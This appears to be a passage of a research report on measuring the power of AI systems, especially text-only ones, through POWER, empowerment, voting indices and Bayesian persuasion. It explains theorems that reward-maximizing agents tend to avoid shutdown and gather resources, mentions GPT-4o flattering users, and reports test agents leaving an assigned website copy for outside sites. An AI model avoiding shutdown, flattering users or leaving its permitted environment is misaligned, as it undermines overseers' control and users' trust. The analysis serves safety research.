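Turner and colleagues also prove theorems about when an agent's best policy is to keep its options open. Suppose an agent must choose between a road to one lasting state and a road that lets it choose between two others, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. Any three different rewards, say 9, 5 and 2, can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The single state gets the highest reward in two of the six, so the agent should take the first road in those two cases and the second road in the other four.

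The theorems generalize this example to cases where the options down one road include a copy of the options down the other. Under certain conditions, for any starting reward function, at least as many reassignments of its rewards among the states favor the wider road as favor the narrower one. Turner and colleagues mean this when they say that "most" reward functions favor keeping options open.

The important application is to shutdown, which modelers often represent as a state that the agent can't leave. There are usually many other states in which the agent could remain. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown, even if it has no special desire to survive. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

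This link to shutdown is one of the main attractions of the view. If power in this sense is useful for most goals, a researcher has some reason to worry about it before she knows an agent's goal. But the theorems only compare states or actions within one environment, not systems in different environments, such as the one that reviewed grants and the one that advised clinicians, and they don't establish how much POWER would be dangerous.

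The theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues warn that trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most" gives equal weight to every way of reassigning the rewards, whereas developers choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage bad behavior. Seeking POWER isn't always the best policy, even in a single environment. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with a probability of only one-third.

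The theorems favor neither answer for the bridge system. "Yes" and "no" each lead to an open or closed bridge, and nothing more can happen after that, so neither answer gives the system more POWER than the other. Shutdown would matter only if, in the model, the engineer could later switch the system off and the system's answer affected whether she did. OpenAI made roughly that kind of decision about whether to switch off GPT-4o, partly because of how users felt about its replies.

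### Estimating empowerment from text

Researchers can calculate these measures exactly for small models. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity of a noisy channel by repeatedly adjusting how often each input is chosen, and Turner and colleagues published code that computes POWER in small deterministic environments. For larger problems, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes channel capacity as "notoriously expensive to compute". Text makes the calculation harder still, because two sentences can describe the same state in different words, and a program that counts states will count that state twice.

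Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner developed EELMA to deal with this problem and described it in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. EELMA works from records of what an agent observed and did. A pretrained language model first turns each piece of text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. EELMA then learns to score how well a later observation fits the current observation alone, and how well it fits the current observation together with the agent's action. It learns both scores by picking out the real later observation from a batch of decoys. The difference between the scores, averaged over many moments, estimates how much knowing the action helps predict the later observation, beyond what could be predicted from the current observation alone.

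Song and colleagues call the result "effective" empowerment. It uses the agent's own pattern of choices instead of the best possible one. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent could do, whereas EELMA measures the control the agent exerts as it normally behaves. An agent that could reach every state but always took the same action in the same situation would have an effective empowerment of 0, so a low estimate is weak evidence that an agent is harmless.

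Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games simple enough for them to calculate effective empowerment directly. In one, a language model moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in the way. In the other, it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlations between EELMA's estimates and the directly calculated values were between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that two lists are in the same order and around 0 means that the orders are unrelated. EELMA was also more accurate than direct counting when Song and colleagues had a language model reword the grid descriptions, with a typical error of 0.05 bits compared with 0.30.

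In another experiment, they removed the instruction to reason step by step before each move. The legal moves, and so the ceiling on empowerment, stayed the same, but effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The models also did worse at the games.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. WebArena is a set of copies of real websites where agents complete tasks such as finding a printer's price range. Song and colleagues ran four models on four sites and compared empowerment with task reward, which was higher when the agent succeeded in fewer steps. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites. With four models and no ties, a rank correlation can't fall between 0.8 and 1, so these figures can't come from one average per model on each site. Song and colleagues may have counted the estimator's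 three training runs separately.

The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship between empowerment and success rate. GPT-4o had the highest empowerment of the three OpenAI models there but the lowest success rate, 12.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. This was higher than for the simpler measures they tried, such as how varied the agent's actions were, but with so few points it could easily be due to chance.

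The agents could also score highly for the wrong reasons. Qwen2.5-32B left the copy of Reddit for outside websites in about 40% of its runs. It failed its tasks but reached many different pages, which raised its estimated empowerment. In a test of customer-service agents that use software tools, larger models had more empowerment and did better on airline tasks. On retail tasks, smaller models had more empowerment because they made many invalid requests and received a wide variety of error messages. The correlation over both kinds of task was 0.71, but it was based on only six points.

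EELMA looks most useful for noticing when an agent gains access to something. Song and colleagues changed one of the websites so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's average estimate was 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate can.) Nothing in EELMA specified that passwords mattered, and the agent received no reward for logging in. This gives some support to the hope that a measure defined without reference to goals could warn people when an agent acquires resources.

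However, the agents in these tests wrote commands that a game, browser or other software carried out, so they weren't text-only systems in the sense used here. No official read their answers with a list of grants already in mind, and no clinician learned over several weeks to take their warnings seriously. EELMA can estimate how much a typed password changes what an agent sees next, but these tests don't show whether it could estimate how much an answer changes what a population of readers believes and does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions.

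Recent work on groups of agents leaves a similar gap. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extend empowerment to several agents that affect one another, such as members of a simulated flock. When they calculate one agent's empowerment, they treat the other agents' actions as interference with that agent's control over its own future. They say that empowerment could in principle also measure influence over others, which is the only way a text-only system can affect the world, but they leave this for future work.

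## Where counting reachable states misjudges text-only systems

Empowerment and POWER are both state-reachability measures, which derive an agent's power from the future states its actions can bring about. Someone who trusts them should be able to score a text-only system and compare its score with that of another system or a robot. The three calculations below attempt this. They were done for this report and don't come from the literature. In each one, a natural way of counting gives an implausible answer. People who favor these measures have some good replies, along with weaker ones.

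### Bits in a grant review and in an unread reply

During the review of humanities grants, Justin Fox gave ChatGPT 1,162 grant descriptions (Fortune (2026) gives 1,163). Each verdict was "Yes" or "No", so together they can carry at most 1,162 bits. A single 100-token reply can carry up to about 1,661 bits, even if it goes into a test log that nobody opens.

If the state includes the transcript, the log records every token of the unread reply exactly as the system wrote it. The channel therefore has no noise, and the reply gives the system the maximum empowerment of 1,661 bits. This is about 500 bits more than the verdicts on more than a thousand grants provide.

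The comparison is a little unfair to the grant review because it leaves out the explanations Fox also asked for. His 120-character limit left about 115 characters free. With 95 characters on a standard keyboard, each reply could carry about 755 more bits, and the whole review about 880,000 bits. But an unread reply of 53,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, would match that. Nearly all of the review's new score comes from the explanations, which seem to have had very little effect on what happened to the grants.

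Now suppose the state records no text, only which grants keep their funding. The unread reply scores 0. The review's score depends on what the officials did with the answers. If they had followed every verdict, the score would be 1,162 bits. In fact, almost no grants survived a "Yes" and at most one in ten survived a "No", so each answer carried at most about 0.055 bits, or 64 bits for all 1,162 grants. Even this assumes that the answers caused the whole difference in survival, which they probably didn't.

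| What the state includes | Unread 100-token reply | Grant review |
|---|---|---|
| The verdicts or the reply, as written | about 1,661 bits | 1,162 bits |
| All text, including explanations | about 1,661 bits | up to about 880,000 bits |
| Only which grants keep their funding | 0 bits | at most about 64 bits |

An obvious reply is that the transcript is the wrong thing to count. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, calculates empowerment only relative to a chosen output variable and number of steps, and treats that choice as part of specifying the model, not as an arbitrary extra. He also shows that when an outside schedule drives events and the modeler mistakes it for the agent's own choice, the agent appears to have 1 bit of empowerment, although the correct model gives 0. Someone who saw that ChatGPT's "Yes" answers matched cancelled grants could make a similar mistake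 if they didn't know that the officials had largely made up their minds already.

This reply deals with the unread log. It is harder to apply to the grant review, because Fox pasted the explanations into a spreadsheet on an official's computer, which is part of the outside world. If the state includes the spreadsheet's contents, the extra bits are counted again. We have a good reason to leave them out, since the explanations changed so little, but we learned that from court testimony, not from the measure. The original definition of empowerment doesn't solve the problem either, because it counts only what the agent can perceive, and a text-only model takes in its own earlier words but may never receive any news of the grants.

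Even without the transcript, a verdict on any grant in the spreadsheet adds the same number of bits to the ceiling, whatever depends on it. According to Fortune, 11 of the grants involved new heating and cooling equipment, and another was for a center on AI ethics.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example in which counting reachable states goes badly wrong. A robot decides which of two sets of controls a person can use for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of her four possible goals. At each step she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set takes her to whichever goal she chooses. She can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none at all, so there are 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized her empowerment would give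 her the useless switches. Most of the 1,661 bits in a 100-token reply are like those switches, because they encode differences in wording that no reader would act on.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also report a result more favorable to empowerment. They generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was one of the person's possible goals, and ranked 50 states in each, once by empowerment and once by a score based on her chances of attaining those goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two rankings put a pair of states in the same order about four times in five. They point out that the setup favors agreement because it contains no useless switches. So bits may be a rough guide to goal attainment when everything that can vary matters to someone, but that condition doesn't hold for a system that writes English.

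Measuring power in bits has a smaller problem that remains whichever state we choose. Suppose a contrary engineer always does the opposite of what the system tells her. The system has 1 bit of empowerment over the bridge, the same as with an obedient engineer. That is reasonable if the system's policy accounts for her contrariness, since "no" then reliably opens the bridge. If it doesn't, the system still has 1 bit of empowerment even though it gets the wrong result every time.

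### POWER and the fineness of the description

POWER includes goals, but it can still rank a system with little influence above one with a lot. Suppose a warehouse robot can settle in any of 100 parking spots, while a text-only adviser tells a government whether to sign a peace treaty, and the government will do whatever it says. The rewards are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The robot's POWER is 100/101, or about 0.990. If peace and war are one state each, the adviser's is 2/3. An agent with no influence at all has a POWER of 1/2.

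The robot's win is already odd, and the result gets worse as the description of the country gets more detailed. Peace and war can each come with many arrangements of traffic, weather and people's lunch plans. Suppose each has m equally likely versions, and the adviser can't select among them. For any one reward function, peace is then worth the average of m random numbers, and war is worth the average of m others.

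Averages of many random numbers lie close together. Each of these has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(12m), so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1/√(6m). For large m the gap follows a bell curve, and its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times that standard deviation, which comes to 0.326/√m. The adviser always obtains the higher of the two averages, which lies above their midpoint by half the gap. Therefore:

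POWER ≈ 0.5 + 0.163/√m

| Versions of each outcome (m) | Adviser's POWER | Adviser's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 100 | 0.516 | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 0.5016 | 1 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5002 | 1 bit |

The formula doesn't account for how different peace is from war. With 10,000 versions of each, the robot's advantage over a powerless agent is about 300 times the adviser's. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, because the final state still shows whether the government signed.

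A defender could fairly object that the country was described in finer detail than the warehouse. If each parking spot is also split into 10,000 versions that the robot can't choose between, the robot's POWER falls to about 0.507, which is still higher than the adviser's but much closer to it. Under these assumptions, POWER stays high only for an agent that can select individual states precisely. A system that acts through people can rarely do that, even if it changes their lives a great deal.

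The trouble comes from treating the rewards as independent. Two versions of peace that differ only in someone's lunch then have rewards as unrelated as those of peace and war, and hardly anyone has goals like that. Turner and colleagues don't require independence, and they say that POWER is sensitive to the choice of reward distribution. They note that if the only reward is for being at a dead end, the dead end has the maximum POWER. The modeler can therefore have all versions of peace share one random reward and all versions of war share another, which makes the adviser's POWER 2/3 again for every m.

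An intermediate case shows how much the result depends on this choice. Let each state's reward be a weighted average of a part that depends only on whether the country is at peace or at war, with weight w, and a part specific to that state, with weight 1 − w. For large m, the adviser's POWER is close to 1/2 + w/6. The robot can choose where to park but can't affect whether the country is at peace or at war, so its POWER is w/2 + (1 − w) × 100/101. The robot's POWER is higher until w reaches about 0.75, and the adviser's is higher after that. At w = 0.7 the robot has 0.647 and the adviser 0.617, while at w = 0.8 the robot has 0.598 and the adviser 0.633.

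Testing the robot or the adviser can't reveal the right value of w, because w expresses how much the country's fate matters, compared with the details, to the goals the modeler has in mind. POWER can still be useful, because a researcher can have sensible views about which goals are plausible without knowing which one an agent has. But having to choose w weakens one of the measure's main attractions, that it seemed to require little knowledge of goals.

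The modeler could instead keep the independent rewards and use coarser states because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Merging all the versions of peace into one state and all the versions of war into another restores the adviser's POWER to 2/3. By the same reasoning, the 100 parking spots should probably merge too, since hardly anyone cares where the robot stops. The robot then has one outcome and a POWER of 1/2, so the ranking reverses.

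This seems to me—

a defender of POWER might say—exactly the right result, and on this pair of systems the defender has a point. But coarser states don't bring in the stakes. A system that decides whether an office orders tea or coffee also chooses between two outcomes, and its POWER is also 2/3. The modeler could give drinks a narrower range of rewards than treaties, but that is again a judgment about what matters, made before the measurement starts.

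### Three voters with two options each

The third calculation uses simple states. Three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a resolution needs 51 to pass. Each shareholder has the same two options, voting "yes" or "no".

The Banzhaf index measures voting power by how often a voter is decisive, meaning that a group large enough to pass the resolution would become too small if that voter left. If we call the shareholders A, B and C, from largest to smallest, the winning groups are A with B (99 votes), A with C (51), and all three (100). Both members of each pair are decisive. In the group of three only A is, because A can win with either of the others, but B and C have only 50 votes between them. A is therefore decisive three times, and B and C once each, so their shares of the power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

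Shareholder B, with 49 votes, has no more power than shareholder C, with one. If the quota rises from 51 to 52, C is never decisive and A and B each have half the power, though each shareholder still has two options.

Lionel Penrose invented the index in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965 to show that the Nassau County board in New York had an unfair voting system. As Banzhaf understood the rules, the six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16. The three largest members were each decisive 16 times. The other three were never decisive, so their votes made no difference.

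Option count clearly fails here, but a defender can reply that neither POWER nor empowerment is an option count, because both account for what happens after the agent acts. Suppose we consider each shareholder in turn while the other two vote by tossing coins. A "yes" from A raises the chance that the resolution passes from 0 to 3/4, while a "yes" from B raises it from 1/4 to 1/2, as does one from C. When an agent has two answers and there are two lasting outcomes with independent rewards, POWER is 1/2 + d/6, where d is the difference the answer makes to the probability of an outcome. A's POWER is therefore 0.625, and B and C each have about 0.542. The amounts above 1/2 are in the ratio 3:1:1, the same as the Banzhaf shares. Empowerment ranks the voters in the same order, with about 0.56 bits for A and 0.05 for each of the others.

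This reply succeeds. Once the other voters are in the model, the state-reachability measures handle the example perfectly well.

But the other voters' behavior does matter. Critics of the Banzhaf index object that real votes aren't coin tosses, and models based on actual voting give different results. If A has already decided to vote "no", B and C can't pass the resolution, even though the rules and options are the same. ChatGPT was in a similar position late in the grant review, when the officials presumed that even grants with a "No" were wasteful.

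### An older dispute about counting options

Economists have argued about a similar question for decades. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, starting from three plausible principles. Any two sets with only one option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare. Together, these principles imply that the amount of freedom depends only on the number of options.

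Pattanaik and Xu thought the counting rule so naive that at least one of the principles had to be rejected, as van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. In their example, someone who can only take a train has as much freedom as someone who can only take a blue car, since neither has a choice. If both can also take a red car, the third principle implies that they still have equal freedom, yet a train and a red car surely offer more choice than a blue car and a red one. A text-only system that can write "Yes" or "Yes, certainly" has two similar options, like the person with two cars.

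Some critics, including Amartya Sen, objected that counting options ignores preferences, since how free a person is depends partly on what she wants, or might want. Others tried to measure how different the options are. One proposal used only the greatest distance between any two options. By that measure, a country that permits only the most extreme political opinions has as much freedom of speech as one that also permits many moderate ones. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested counting groups of similar options rather than single options, but this ignores degrees of difference. For example, a blue train differs much less from a red bus than from a glass of red wine.

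Van Hees tried to repair the third principle by making the effect of a new option depend on its distance from the nearest option already in the set. This leads to a contradiction with as few as four evenly spaced options, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. A person who can take only one week and a person who can take only four have equal freedom. If both then gain the option of three weeks, which is further from one than from four, the first person has more freedom. If both next gain the option of two weeks, which is equally close to the nearest option each already has, the first person still has more. But if they gain two weeks first and three weeks second, the other person ends up with more freedom, even though each has the same final options as before. Van Hees got similar results from other ways of measuring distance.

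Not everyone accepts that variety should count. Carter (2004) argues that economists and philosophers have conflated freedom with freedom of choice, and that separating them may help settle whether similarity between options matters. Van Hees himself thinks that preferences affect the value of freedom but not its amount. Someone could similarly defend option count as a measure of power by saying that the number of reachable states gives the amount of power, while the stakes determine how much that power matters. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone decide which systems to guard, because that decision depends on how much the power matters.

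The closest parallel to the problem with POWER is in Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), which ranks sets of options using a collection of possible preferences. With one collection, options the person wouldn't choose have no value; with another, every option has the same value, which gives Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. Counting options therefore still makes a particular assumption about what people want. The independent rewards that pushed the adviser's score to its minimum are a similar assumption.

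### Comparisons within one model

Turner and colleagues could object to comparing the robot with the adviser. They describe power-seeking as relative, and they never claimed that 0.990 in a warehouse means more power than 0.5016 in a government.

The objection is correct, and comparisons of POWER hold up well. Suppose the government can switch the adviser off before asking about the treaty, and will sign the treaty if the adviser is off. With 10,000 versions of each outcome, the adviser's POWER is 0.5 if it is off and 0.5016 if it stays on. Dividing the outcomes more finely shrinks the difference but never reverses it. For the half of reward functions that favor war, an optimal adviser does better by staying on, and for the other half it does no worse. An agent can therefore have an incentive to avoid shutdown even when its POWER is very close to the minimum, at least if it pursues its goals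 optimally.

Some pairs of options can't be ranked by power, even within a single model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power that would be useful for almost any goal can rank all the options an agent might face. For example, an adviser might have to choose between a role in treaty decisions and a role in lunch orders. Neither role includes the other, and each is better for some goals. The paper argues that predictions about power-seeking are more reliable when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A system that comments on clinicians' notes is far from that position.

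*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that a leading power-seeking theorem treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and that an agent could seek this kind of power out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity. The paper contrasts this with three notions of human disempowerment distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales, none of which matches the theorem's notion of power. A system's score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether the system threatens anyone.

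Option count does not measure power by itself. It gives all three shareholders the same score, and it changes when the same situation is described at a different level of detail. The more sophisticated scores can't be interpreted by themselves either, because 64 bits or a POWER of 0.5016 means little until someone specifies the states and, for POWER, the rewards. They can still support comparisons within a fixed model if the modeler has good reasons for what it includes. In Penda's clinics, the AI model wrote the same kinds of alerts for both groups of clinicians. If the state records what clinicians decided, the alerts hidden from them have an empowerment of 0 and the visible ones have more than 0. That order is correct, and it would stay the same if the state also recorded the weather.

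A fair comparison of the robot and the adviser would require one model that includes both. The robot would be easy to model, since it drives to a spot and stops. Most of the work would go into modeling what the government does after it reads the adviser's answer.

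## The view that readers belong inside the model

One can accept all of those results and blame the models rather than the measures. A model with no readers in it gave an unread reply 1,661 bits. A model that recorded traffic and lunch plans, which nobody had asked the treaty adviser about, pushed the adviser's POWER down to the minimum. On this view, the range of futures an agent can bring about is a good measure of power as long as the model includes the people who read the system's words, with some account of how they respond, and describes the world by outcomes that people care about, such as whether a grant survives.

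The bridge example does both on a small scale, since it includes an engineer who follows the answer four times in five, but that figure is only an assumption. Economists have tried to derive readers' responses from what the readers believe and want. One of their theories, Bayesian persuasion, gives definite results on how much a sender can do with very few messages.

### A prosecutor with two messages

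*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants justice. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the result truthfully.

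Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also incriminates each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get a report of "guilty". The judge knows that only half of these reports are correct, but that is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60. The other 40 defendants get a report of "innocent", which is always correct.

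The judge knows what the prosecutor wants and how he designed the investigation, so he hasn't fooled her. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without reading anything.

The judge's reasoning also limits what the prosecutor can achieve. If she updates her beliefs correctly, her beliefs after the possible reports, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the belief she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. Here the average is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Every conviction requires a belief of at least 50%, so if more than 60% of defendants were convicted, her average belief would be above 30%. A prosecutor who could choose among 10^500 reports would still get no more than 60% of defendants convicted.

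In general, if a sender can achieve a result with some set of messages, he can also achieve it with messages that each recommend an action, which the receiver then takes. He therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. Justin Fox could either cancel a grant or keep it, so even a perfect persuader would have needed only two messages, at least if Fox reasoned correctly. A system that could only write "Yes" or "No" had that many.

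The prosecutor's influence comes from the rule that connects his reports to the facts. For a language model, that rule is its policy, and even a two-word system can have many policies. The amount of information in the reports is a poor measure of their effect. A perfect investigation gives the judge about 0.88 bits of information about guilt, while the one he prefers gives her about 0.28 bits and leads to twice as many convictions.

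The effect also depends on what the judge believes beforehand. Below a prior of 50%, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is twice the prior, so it is 20% if one defendant in ten is guilty and 98% if 49 in 100 are. At 50% or above, the judge convicts without an investigation and the prosecutor has nothing to gain. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) tested the theory with language models as both persuaders and audience, and found that the audience's prior beliefs strongly affected the results. Late in the grant review, a sender who wanted cancellations would also have had almost nothing to gain.

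### When more messages help

A two-word system loses something when its readers have more than two options. Suppose an official can fund one of three projects or none. Project A is the best of the three with probability 50%, B with probability 30% and C with probability 20%, and she funds a project only if she is at least 90% sure that it is the best. An adviser wants her to fund a project and doesn't care which. With three messages, the adviser can tell her which project is best, and she always funds one. With two, the adviser does best to send one message whenever A is best, and also in just enough other cases that the message leaves her 90% sure of A. She then funds a project about 56% of the time (0.5 divided by 0.9).

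In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) prove for the general case that if a sender has k messages, one more can add at most 2/(k − 1) times his current payoff. A third message can therefore triple his payoff, but a twelfth adds at most 20% and a 102nd at most 2%. Extra messages stop helping once he has as many as the number of actions open to the receiver or the number of states of the world, whichever is smaller. So a small vocabulary can be a handicap, but its size matters only relative to what the reader might do.

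Capacity in bits matters when a sender must cover many decisions through one narrow channel. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, describe a firm with many projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Its investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. If the firm can send a one-bit message per project, it can get 4/7 of the projects approved, or about 57%.

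Now the investors allow only half as many messages. If the firm describes half its projects and stays silent about the rest, the share approved falls to 2/7, or 29%. Using each message for a pair of projects raises the share to one-third. With a very large number of projects and a suitable code that ties them all together, it approaches 52%, so halving the channel lowers the share by only about five percentage points. Le Treust and Tomala's general result gives the sender's best payoff as a function of channel capacity, the quantity that also defines empowerment. Capacity therefore does limit persuasion, but the example shows that the limit can be much looser than one would expect from the number of bits.

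### What the theory assumes

All of this assumes that the receiver knows how the sender's messages depend on the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the standard model, in which the sender publicly commits to a rule before anyone knows what message it will produce, and the receiver sees both the rule and the message. That assumption is reasonable for schools that publish their grading policies or prosecutors who must disclose evidence that favors the accused, but much less reasonable for language models. Fox had no way of knowing what made ChatGPT answer "Yes", and OpenAI didn't foresee how much its update to GPT-4o would flatter people.

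*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to replace the earlier commitment by having the persuader explain its disclosure rule during the conversation, but a reader would still need some reason to believe the explanation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so 60% remains an upper limit for a prosecutor whom nobody trusts.

The sender also has to know what the receiver believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge reasons correctly, her belief in guilt is between 50% and 100% when she convicts and between 0% and 50% when she acquits, so the share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. A prosecutor who guesses this share wrong may choose an investigation that is slightly too lenient on the innocent, or one so harsh that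 the judge stops believing it.

The assumption that matters most for safety is that the receiver reasons correctly. If a judge takes each report of "guilty" at face value, without considering how the prosecutor produced it, the prosecutor can use a test that incriminates everybody, and the judge will convict every defendant. The theory's limit on what a message can do applies only to careful readers.

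### One adviser and a million readers

A much cruder model of the reader is enough to show what bits measure. Suppose an adviser writes to someone who has a 50% chance of adopting a habit, such as always wearing a bicycle helmet. The chance rises to 60% if the adviser recommends it and falls to 40% if the adviser recommends against it. Seeing whether the reader wears a helmet then reveals little about what the adviser wrote. About 0.971 bits of the 1-bit message remain uncertain, so the capacity of the channel is about 0.029 bits.

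If the adviser sends the same message to a million people, who decide independently, about 600,000 or 400,000 of them will wear helmets, depending on the message. Anyone who counts the helmets can work out which message was sent. But there were only two possible messages, so the adviser has at most 1 bit of empowerment. If the adviser can instead choose each person's message separately, the capacities add up to about 29,000 bits.

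| Arrangement | Empowerment | Difference the adviser can make to the average number of helmet wearers |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | about 0.029 bits | 0.2 |
| One message to 100 readers | about 0.92 bits | 20 |
| One message to a million readers | just under 1 bit | 200,000 |
| A million separate messages | about 29,000 bits | 200,000 |

Increasing the number of readers from 100 to a million multiplies the number of people affected by 10,000 but adds less than 0.1 bits. Sending a million separate messages instead of one adds about 29,000 bits, but it doesn't let the adviser get even one more person to wear a helmet. Bits therefore measure how much the adviser can vary its treatment of readers, not how many readers change what they do. OpenAI's decision to keep or withdraw the flattering GPT-4o resembles the single message, and it affected a very large number of people.

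Kamenica's survey describes a related difference between private and public messages. A sender who writes to each reader privately needs at most one combination of messages for each combination of actions the readers might take. For a million readers with two actions each, that limit is 2^1,000,000 combinations. A sender who must tell everyone the same thing never needs more messages than there are states of the world.

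Personalization matters a great deal for some outcomes, for example if the adviser wants children but not adults to wear helmets. A defender of this view would say that the state should record only the outcome. If the state records how many people wear helmets but not who they are, the million separate messages are worth between 6 and 7 bits instead of 29,000.

Now suppose the million people vote on a law that would make helmets compulsory, with the same probabilities as before. Support of 60% or 40% is so far from half that chance can't realistically reverse the result, so one message settles the vote and a million separate messages can do no more. If the state records only whether the law passes, both arrangements have 1 bit, while the single reader who shifts by ten points either way still has 0.029 bits.

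This ranking is much better than the one in the table. But the adviser would have the same 1 bit over a single obedient reader's helmet, so the score still doesn't reflect how much is at stake.

### Measuring success instead of bits

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI systems to preserve human power, and they measure a person's power by her success at reaching goals instead of by bits of influence. They start with a list of goals, each defined as a set of states that count as success. For each goal, they calculate the probability that the person would reach it if she pursued it, discounted for delay. This discounted probability is her goal attainment, and it depends on a model of how she and other people behave, including their mistakes.

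They then combine the results into a single score in bits:

I = log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the person's attainment of goal g, and the exponent ζ is greater than 1, with a suggested value of 2. A person who can be sure of reaching whichever of two goals she chooses has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. With four goals and only a 50% chance of reaching each, she has log2(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because the exponent gives more weight to reliable success. Goals she can't reach add nothing.

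An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment would offer her as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's score also accounts for the fact that people sometimes pick the wrong item from a long menu, so a shorter menu can score higher. In their example, a parameter β measures how carefully she chooses, with 0 meaning at random. When ζ is 2, the best menu has about e^β − 1 items. For β = 3 that is 19 items, and she would get the one she wanted about 53% of the time.

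They proposed the measure for people, and an AI adviser may not have goals at all. It still makes sense to ask how often a given outcome would follow if the adviser aimed at it. Suppose the possible goals are that the reader wears a helmet and that the reader doesn't, and that the adviser always recommends whatever it is aiming at:

| How the reader responds | Empowerment | Average success over the two goals |
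|---|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 1 bit | 100% |
| Follows it 60% of the time | 0.029 bits | 60% |
| Ignores it and decides by a coin toss | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always does the opposite, unknown to the adviser | 1 bit | 0% |

Attainment rises with the reader's compliance, as it should, and it handles the contrary reader much better than empowerment does. The problem is in the third row, where an adviser that changes nothing still succeeds half the time, because half of its readers would have made the choice it was aiming for anyway. In the grant review, a system that aimed for cancellations would have succeeded at least nine times in ten, whatever it wrote.

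### How attainment and influence are related

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the number of bits an observer would learn, on average, about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

guaranteed minimum from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information that her actual actions transmit ≤ empowerment

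The proof traces information from people's goals to the results they get. If people usually achieve their goals, an observer can often guess the goal from the result, so a high success rate means that results must reveal at least a certain amount about goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate this minimum with Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of guessing wrongly to the information available. Goals affect the world only through people's actions, so results can't reveal more about goals than those actions transmit. Empowerment is defined as the most that actions could transmit under the best possible habits, so a person's actual habits can't transmit more than that.

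None of these inequalities holds in reverse. The board of seven useless switches gives a person 9 bits of empowerment, but she attains none of the four goals she might have, and how she flips the switches reveals nothing about which one she has. Adding switches can make this gap arbitrarily large.

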